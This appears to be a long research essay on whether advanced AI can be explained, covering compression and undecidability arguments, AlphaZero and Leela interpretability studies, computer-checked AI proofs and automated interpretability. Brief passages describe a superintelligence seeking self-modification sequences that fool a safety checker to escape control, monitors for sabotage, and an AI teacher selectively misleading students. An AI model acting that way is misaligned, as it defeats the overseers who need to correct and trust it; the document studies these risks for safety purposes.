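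Going through the file of a model that is small by current standards would take a person three years without sleep. GPT-3 would take about 530 years, and a model with a trillion parameters about 3,000. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make a similar calculation and add that remembering the file would be even harder. The record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits, while the small model's file has 16 billion bits.

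Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that for certain decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. For example, a network might use 100 facts about a loan applicant. A list of all 100, with the network's weights, is useless to the applicant. An explanation that names only the two most important is readable, but it leaves out 98 facts that also contributed.

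Yampolskiy supports the general claim with a counting argument about compression. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each three-bit string its own shorter code. The same holds at every length, and fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. If the string that records a decision and its reasons cannot be shortened, any shorter explanation must leave something out.

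The counting is correct, but it does not show that any real model's decisions are among the strings that cannot be shortened. Most strings are random, while a trained network has learned regularities, which make shortening possible. A short explanation of a decision can also be completely accurate without covering every input. For example, if the network refuses everyone with this applicant's income and debt, whatever the other 98 facts are, one sentence can explain the refusal. Not every decision will have such an explanation, and proving one for a large network may be difficult, but Yampolskiy's argument does not rule them out.

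### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang put the size argument on a firmer footing. They proved that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions:

1. The task is complex.
2. The AI performs it well.
3. The explanation is short enough for a person to understand.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

By "completely faithful" they mean that a computer could use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone liked. The proof also covers explanations of the model's internal steps, if one counts the activations as part of the output. For a question x with the right answer y, they showed that

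−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the AI gives to the right answer, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. The explanation is |e| characters long, with at most L bits per character. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question, a standard measure of complexity, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI or the question.

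The inequality holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation can use it to build a program that produces the right answer, y. The explanation gives the AI's probabilities, and roughly −log Q(y | x) more bits are enough to pick out y, since likely answers can have short codes. The explanation and the code together form a program for y, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

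The theorem is sound, but the limit it sets is often very low. A program can contain the answer, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of the answer. For a one-word loan decision, the inequality therefore sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. For a 500-word reply, the minimum cannot be much more than 500 words. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to the whole model by noting that a complete account must be at least about as long as the account for any single input. That does not show that it must be anywhere near as long as the file of parameters. The inequality also reveals little about tasks that are merely unpredictable. Even a perfect model gives any particular run of 100 coin tosses a tiny probability, which alone makes the first term large enough to satisfy the inequality.

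The size argument is much stronger when applied to many answers together, and in this form it is a convincing argument against understanding everything. Suppose a model has learned a million unrelated ten-digit phone numbers. Anyone with a complete account of the model could recover all of them, so the account must contain about 33 million bits for the phone numbers alone. A model that has learned much of what people have written must contain a great many such facts, and no summary can remove them and still be complete.

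### What people can leave out

Incompleteness may not matter much. In the phone number example, "The model finds the name in a stored list and returns the number beside it" is a good explanation of how the model answers, although it contains no phone numbers. Suzuki and Wang similarly conclude from their own theorem that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume every explanation will be incomplete. They acknowledge that the theorem does not apply to explanations that are nearly faithful.

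Nanda and colleagues explain how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Much of what their explanation leaves out is noise. A completely faithful account would have to reproduce that noise, making it longer and less useful for understanding how the network adds.

People also manage large systems by dividing the work. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the team that designs the wing can rely on a short specification of the engine. This reply to the size argument is weaker for neural networks. If 3,000 people shared the trillion-parameter file, they could read it in a year and learn almost nothing, because a page of weights means little by itself. Engineers design aircraft parts so that people can understand them separately, but training isn't designed to produce such parts. Researchers are finding some in current models,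 but understanding the connections between them is a separate problem.

A single decision can also be hard to understand if the reasoning behind it is long. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could follow that justification, but no person could check one with a billion branches. A simple program might be able to check it, but the proof would still show only that the move was right, without explaining how the chess program found it.

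### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some sceptics argue that checking even one property of an advanced AI is impossible in principle. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs do, such as "always gives a safe output". Rice proved that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

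*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduces the theorem with a very simple property, whether a program adds 1 to any number it receives. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program adds 1.
2. Take any program M and any input i. Write a new program that receives a number n, runs M on i, ignores the result, and then returns n + 1.
3. If M eventually stops, the new program adds 1. If M runs for ever, the new program never returns anything.
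4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, so the checker cannot exist. The same proof works if "adds 1" is replaced with "behaves safely". *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that no method can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether all its outputs would pass a given test.

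*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs, does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. Anyone can see that a program consisting of "return n + 1" adds 1. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as it is right whenever it gives a verdict. It does not cover properties of how a program is built, such as whether certain weights are zero.

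A fixed neural network is an especially clear exception. It has a set number of layers, so it always finishes, and it accepts a limited number of inputs. Melo and colleagues note that if the input has L bits, a program can settle any such question by trying all 2ᴸ cases. But this can take too long to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts, and a computer testing a billion prompts a second would need about ten million years to try them all. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the number of cases has about 4,700 digits.

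The real difficulty is therefore practical and doesn't come from Rice's theorem. Checking every input is possible in principle but infeasible, so people need a shortcut, such as a proof that covers many inputs at once. Melo and colleagues suggest avoiding the search by adding a program that tests each answer before releasing it and substitutes a harmless one if the answer fails. This guarantees that every released answer passes the test, even if nobody understands the model. But someone has to write a test that recognises harmful answers, and when a superintelligence gives advice on an unfamiliar subject, writing that test may require much of the knowledge people lack.

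Undecidability can return when a model runs in a loop, as an agent does when it acts, observes the result and acts again, because the loop may not be guaranteed to end. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps to prevent this. Real computers also have finite memory, so questions about what they will do are always decidable in principle, but again the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

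Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system. If decisions are like conjectures and explanations are like proofs, some decisions must have no explanation. The comparison fails when the question is why a model gave an output, because the record of the finished computation is a proof that this model turns this input into this output. Such a proof always exists, though it may be too long to read.

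### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the strongest recent version of the undecidability argument. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a program can check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though in the worst case this is impractical. But a superintelligence could rewrite its own code, and a certificate for one version would not cover later versions.

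Gumbau Mezquita proved that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no method can decide in every case whether a safe system will stay safe after its next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the change" instead of "is safe". A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 also rules out a general method for checking every possible finite system in advance. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can be permanently certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer truly general.

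The last step depends on a definition of generality that includes unrestricted self-modification. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system thinks, which does not require the system to rewrite itself without limits. A developer could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, which a simple program then checks. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and counts it as a sacrifice of generality or speed. It is a sacrifice, because the checker will reject some safe changes that nobody has managed to prove safe. Developers would have to weigh that drawback, but it does not amount to an impossibility.

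Gumbau Mezquita shows that any checker with limited tests or time, unless it arbitrarily rejects good evidence, would approve every stage of some sequence of self-modifications even though the system was violating the rule all along. Such a sequence is not necessarily likely, since an ordinary program would have no reason to follow it. But a superintelligence that wanted to escape control and knew how the checker worked might look for one.

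### Concepts that people lack

A model could be small enough to study and still be hard to understand because its concepts are unfamiliar. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that some machine concepts have no human equivalent. One of its examples is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and AlphaGo won the game, but according to the paper nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind the move.

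They reject the hope that better models will come to share human concepts. The gap between model and human concepts may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but a system that can do what no person can do is likely to rely on ideas that no person has. They propose inventing new words for such concepts, which would also remind researchers not to assume too much. Someone who labels a neuron "sentiment" will tend to overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

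Hewitt and colleagues accept the objection that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, but argue that long descriptions make communication clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good case for new vocabulary, but the concession weakens the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond understanding, because people can still grasp a concept that takes a long description.

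To test the idea, they added a new word to a Gemma model and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's existing parameters unchanged. In one experiment, the word was meant to capture Gemma's own notion of a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is modest, but when asked for a "not good" answer, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits the low scores it often gave its own refusals.

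In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could explain in English the new words it had been trained on. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, and asked Gemma what each word meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. On average, the words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour and the descriptions 83%. But for a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the word produced the full effect and its description only 32%. People understand that habit, so a model's failure to describe a concept doesn't show that the concept is alien.

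The strangest result involved a new word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to make Gemma answer in one sentence. When asked for synonyms of the word, Gemma suggested "lack". The researchers then asked for "a lack answer", and Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the new word, also gave shorter replies, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. The association is odd, but brevity is an ordinary human concept. Google developed both models, so their agreement may come from similar training.

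### Searching for a representation without a name

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a stronger possibility, that a model uses a distinction people could not express adequately even with complete access to its activations. They call this a xeno-representation. Their hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, and a legal exception that changes how a rule applies. A person might label it "violated expectations", but the label would only approximate the more precise pattern the model uses.

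Another counting argument starts from the fact that any set of a network's internal states defines a possible distinction between the states in the set and those outside it. A network with only 20 possible states would already have 2²⁰ such distinctions, or about a million. An idealised network with infinitely many states has more distinctions than there are finite descriptions, so some distinctions must have no finite description. Real networks have finitely many states, so for them the argument shows only that most distinctions would take impractically long to describe.

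Almost all of these distinctions are arbitrary collections of states that the network never uses. The argument therefore shows only that xeno-representations could exist. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experiment to determine whether any do. They also warn against treating the familiar concepts found so far as evidence that models contain nothing else, because researchers usually look for concepts they can already name and judge their methods by whether the results have sensible labels.

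They propose searching in the opposite order. Researchers would first find a pattern that recurs across many inputs, then intervene on it to see whether it affects the model's behaviour, and only then try to say what it means. A pattern that passed the first two steps but fit no attempted label would be only a candidate, because a missing label may reflect poor tools, as it did at first with some activations of Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron.

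### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the most sweeping claim of this kind. Cheng argues that if people could fully explain a language model, they could write readable rules that describe everything it does. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a program like MYCIN that follows handwritten rules. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules must miss part of what the model does, and that this part is what makes it valuable.

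The weaknesses of the expert systems that people have built do not show that every possible set of rules would share them. Those systems were weak because their makers had to get the rules from experts, who could not put much of their knowledge into words. Rules extracted from a trained model would not have that limitation. Cheng replies that more rules would not help, because no list of separate rules can capture quantities that continuously affect one another. When carving an ox, for example, the best angle of the wrist depends on the force, which depends on the position of the blade. However, scientists routinely describe such relationships with equations, and a language model is itself a long list of discrete instructions acting on numbers of limited precision.

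Cheng's claim also has direct counterexamples, such as the clock network, which was valuable for its ability to add and was no worse at addition after Nanda and colleagues explained it. A more defensible version of the claim is that the most capable models depend on so many interacting quantities that a complete set of rules would be too long to read, which is the size argument again. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of causes inside a model are still useful, especially for finding dangerous blind spots.

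### Whether people could learn a machine's concepts

People learn new concepts all the time, and may need only a good teacher to understand an unfamiliar one. Researchers have taught four top grandmasters chess ideas from the program AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues stress that a learner must already be close to understanding an idea to grasp it with help, which is why the researchers chose such strong players.

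Yampolskiy doubts that anyone would be close enough in intelligence to a superintelligence to understand it. Parents tell a young child that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, because an explanation of DNA would mean nothing to the child. A superintelligence might have to simplify as much for the cleverest adult, who might not notice. Yampolskiy suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above about 250 would be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored that high. The IQ argument is weak because IQ compares people with one another and does not measure how difficult ideas are.

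A better reply to the comparison with children is that adults can write things down, build on earlier results and follow instructions of any length, given enough time. Yampolskiy concedes that people may in theory be able to compute whatever a machine can, but says they would fail in practice. If so, a concept is out of reach because of the amount of preparation it requires. People can learn an idea that takes a year of study, but one that depends on 10,000 other new ideas would be as inaccessible to them as an alien one. However, a person might need only a few of these ideas to understand a single decision.

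There is some evidence that different networks arrive at similar concepts, in which case what people learned from one model would help them understand the next. Pierucci and colleagues describe a debate about how far this similarity goes. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, increasingly capable models converge on a shared picture of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Other researchers corrected the comparisons for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, but they still found agreement between models about which things are most similar to each other.

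Two models could share a concept that no person has, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. Training data provides a closer link to human thought, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Their concepts should therefore overlap heavily with human ones, and the neurons and features that researchers have labelled suggest that they do. This is reassuring about current language models, but less so about a superintelligence that learned mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself.

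An overseer may not need to understand an alien concept to check a model for one property. If a certain internal pattern always appears shortly before a model sabotages a task, a monitor can watch for that pattern without anyone knowing what it represents. But someone must first recognise the sabotage to find the connection. Safety tests look for behaviour that people can already describe, such as deception or power-seeking, so people might never look for the cause of a harmful strategy that fits none of these descriptions.

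## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

No superintelligence exists yet, so the closest thing researchers can study is a system that outperforms people at one thing. The best chess programs have been stronger than any person since the late 1990s, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. Researchers have looked inside the chess programs in some detail, but with the mathematical systems they have mostly had only the output to study.

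### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search program uses those numbers to explore lines of play and choose a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They wrote formulas for more than 100 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took others, such as king safety, from the handwritten rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to every layer at many stages of training. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on new ones. They also fitted probes to the raw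 board and to an untrained network, to make sure any success came from what AlphaZero had learned.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training, then improved quickly. The network learned the value of the pieces first, and settled on relative values close to those in chess textbooks. King safety, threats and mobility began to influence its estimate of who would win only later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, saw a similar order in games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He had not yet seen the other results, which makes the agreement more convincing.

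A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The human concepts explained the earlier layers better than the later ones. Probe accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, and most of the patterns that a separate method found in later layers remain unexplained. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to recover as AlphaZero became stronger. The human concepts may therefore miss the ideas that make AlphaZero better than people.

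An explanation of one trained network may not apply to another, either. In one common opening, two training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while two others gave almost as high a probability to a different reply. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that human play lacks. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a list of numbers v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

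v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the same list for a rejected line. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) then (4, 6) in the preferred line, and (1, 2) then (2, 5) in the rejected one. The list v = (1, 0) works because the first number is higher in the preferred line both times. The second number is lower at first and then higher, so it cannot explain the preference by itself. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

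Researchers searched positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since the right move there probably depended on something learned late in training. This produced many candidates, which then had to pass two tests.

The first test was whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, this training should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

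The second test was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in the activations that each set produced. They then tried to rebuild the concept from each set of directions:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if this score was positive however many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A positive score means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, though some human player may still have had the idea.

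Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any label or description of the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

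| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who learned from random AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate that effect from learning a particular concept, but the study had none.

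One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but it left White better off because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. Without that advance, White would have been losing.

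A strong player can follow this explanation once shown the moves. It is harder to say what the puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but they acknowledge that this may not capture all of it. The grandmasters seem to have learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves even though no one had fully put the concept into words.

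Orgad and colleagues cite the study as one of the few in which knowledge of a network's internals had a specific, tested use. But a 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went too far in describing AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The researchers tested only 13 concepts, after discarding nearly all the candidates because they were hard to teach or not new enough.

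### Looking ahead inside Leela

A list of concepts does not explain how a network chooses a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. It examines whether Leela's network considers future moves even without the search program.

The network processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so researchers can find the activations for a given square. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

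To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Across about 22,500 puzzles, doing this on the square of the player's second move weakened the network's preference for the correct first move, on average by enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Doing it on the most influential unrelated square would lower that probability only to about 37%. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

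This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions, but the researchers chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so the finding may not apply to ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The network also seemed to look ahead along more than one line of play, because disrupting the squares of one line often made it choose the other.

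Knowing this mechanism is not enough to predict which move Leela will play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the complete network got wrong, including some with a checkmate only a few moves away. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In most of them the correct line involved a sacrifice, and the last layers often switched to a quieter move.

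Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the correct answer. When they steered the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same change raised its score on a general set from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved before. This is strong evidence that the preference plays a part, but they have not found how the network implements it. Someone who had discovered only the look-ahead circuit would have mispredicted the network's move.

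These experiments also concern only part of a superhuman system. Without search, Leela's network plays at roughly the level of a very strong human. The complete program is much stronger because it examines many positions before moving, and explaining one pass through the network does not explain that search.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

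Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code was in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several separate checking programs had accepted the whole proof, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The organisations behind Lean and its main library expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

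None of these checks required anyone to understand Claude. The activations that led Claude to a step in its proof do not affect whether the step is valid. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, and the answer is equally certain however the factors were found.

People have to read what the theorem says and check what the proof assumes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), an essay calling for more public support for mathematics, describes two attempts to put another AI result into Lean. In one, an automated system filled a gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. In the other, a team left two of the deepest results as unproved assumptions. A checker can be entirely reliable and still accept code that does not state what people think it states.

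Other major results now have computer-checked proofs. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, fully into Lean. In October the company released 706 results at once, according to Williams. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the accompanying Lean proofs and checking that they were consistent, without understanding any of them.

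### True, but nobody can say why

A correct proof can be very hard to understand. McBurnett reports that nobody had read the Riemann proof through by the end of November, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages, after first giving a figure of more than 250,000 as a joke. Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary, so its length may reflect how the proof was assembled more than how difficult its ideas are.

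The proof may contain no alien ideas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador finds that it apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. This is only a first impression, because Zador is not a mathematician and based the analysis on automated sorting of the proof's steps. If it is right, the obstacle to understanding the proof is the number of steps, which people can reduce by finding shorter routes and grouping steps under general ideas.

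Mathematicians had already done this with a smaller result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into a form others could use. Park stresses that people had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument first. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues that mathematicians should now give more credit for this kind of work and less for proving a result first.

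In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it does not weaken the evidence that the theorem is true. The insight may also come later from another argument. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have largely forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's original proof, while Évariste Galois's more general framework transformed algebra.

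A short and beautiful version of the Riemann proof would show mathematicians why the theorem is true, but they would still not know how Claude chose the steps or what else it can do.

### Why a plan has no proof checker

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, because the proof contains everything the checker uses. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises. In mathematics, the premises are usually axioms that people accepted long before the AI existed, and the conclusion is a precise statement that people can read.

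Suppose instead that a superintelligence designs a plan for running a country's electricity grid and proves that no power line will ever overload. Even if the proof is valid, the plan could fail because the model of the grid left out the effect of a heatwave. The plan could also prevent overloads but leave the operators unable to take back control, if nobody thought to rule that out. Park makes the same general point, that a valid proof may start from false premises or serve the wrong objective. To avoid both problems, someone would have to state in Lean everything people want from the plan and every relevant fact about the world.

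People can sometimes rely on a policy without a proof if they can test it. In most positions, nobody has proved that AlphaZero's move is the best, but anyone with the program can let it play 1,000 games and count the wins. Chess makes this easy because each game has a clear result and a loss does no damage. An economic reform is harder to test because a country can try it only once under the same conditions, the effects may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether it worked. Testing a plan to hand over control of the armed forces could do irreversible harm.

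Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If that is right, AI systems may build an impressive record on tasks with clear answers while people still have no good way to judge the systems' plans. That record would be evidence of ability, but much weaker evidence that a system's plans serve the people who asked for them.

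A computer can still check some parts of a plan. Park proposes that when AI systems do reasoning with serious consequences, they should state the claims on which a decision depends in a form that a computer can verify. Engineers could then accept the grid plan's calculations without trusting its author, and concentrate on its premises and goals. This would save engineers work, although the premises and goals are often the hardest parts for people to judge.

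### What would be different with a superintelligence

Proof checking would carry over to a superintelligence better than anything else in these examples. A sound checker gives the same result whether or not the proof's author is honest, so people could use a theorem from a superintelligence they did not trust. They would need to guard against errors in the checker that the system might exploit, which is a good reason to use several independent checkers.

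Researchers have found human concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess without human training data. This weakens the argument that such a system must think in alien terms. But AlphaZero had the same board, rules and goal as human players, and any player who ignored the value of a queen would lose. A superintelligence would share the physical world with people, so it would probably have concepts of objects and causes that people could recognise. It might have less use for human ideas of fairness or consent, and chess provides no evidence about those.

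People could probably also learn some of a superintelligence's ideas from examples, at least where experts already knew most of what they needed, but it would be harder to tell whether what they learned was true. The grandmasters' scores measured how often they agreed with AlphaZero, which makes sense in chess because AlphaZero's moves win games. If a superintelligence taught economics to officials and they agreed with it more often afterwards, the same measure would not show whether it had taught them something true or only persuaded them.

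AlphaZero also had no incentive to mislead its students. Its training rewarded it for playing well, and Schut and colleagues drew the lessons from lines of play it had generated to choose its own moves. A superintelligence that knew it was teaching could choose examples for their effect on the students. Even if every example were correct, it could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

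## Using AI systems to explain AI systems

Nanda and colleagues explained the clock network, which had only 512 neurons, by hand. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to process each token. No team of people could work through a network of that size part by part, so the main proposal is to have AI systems interpret it. The explainers would improve along with the models they explain. But an explainer is usually an opaque neural network too, so people need some reason to believe its explanations.

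### From descriptions to experiments

An influential early attempt, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, using the much larger GPT-4 as the explainer. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
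2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a second model only the description, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a test text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose the description is "ships" and the test text is "the old ship sank". The neuron's real activations for the four words are 0, 0, 6 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, nearly perfect, although the description does not account for the neuron's response to "sank".

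Even by this lenient measure, most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. More capable explainers wrote better descriptions, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores also fell sharply as the model being studied grew, which is a bad sign for a method meant to work on larger models.

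A correlation also reveals nothing about what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might tell the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate description in both cases. A better score comes from replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how far the model's output moves:

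score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If the average activation changes the output by 0.10 and the predicted activations change it by 0.04, the score is 0.6. This score takes much more computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlations.

Later systems added experiments. MAIA, an MIT group's agent for studying image models, can propose what a neuron responds to, generate or edit pictures to test the idea, and revise it based on the results. Atkinson and Feucht report that, for artificial neurons whose function the researchers knew, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used in November 2026 to describe a language model's neurons also ran experiments.

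Current agents can also choose their own methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes agents that choose among probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding programs to suit the question. Some models can work without tools. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra and other leading models interpreted and modified the weights of a neural network written out as text. This only works if the network is small enough to fit in a prompt, so the method is still far from letting one frontier model interpret another.

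### Looking for a planted flaw

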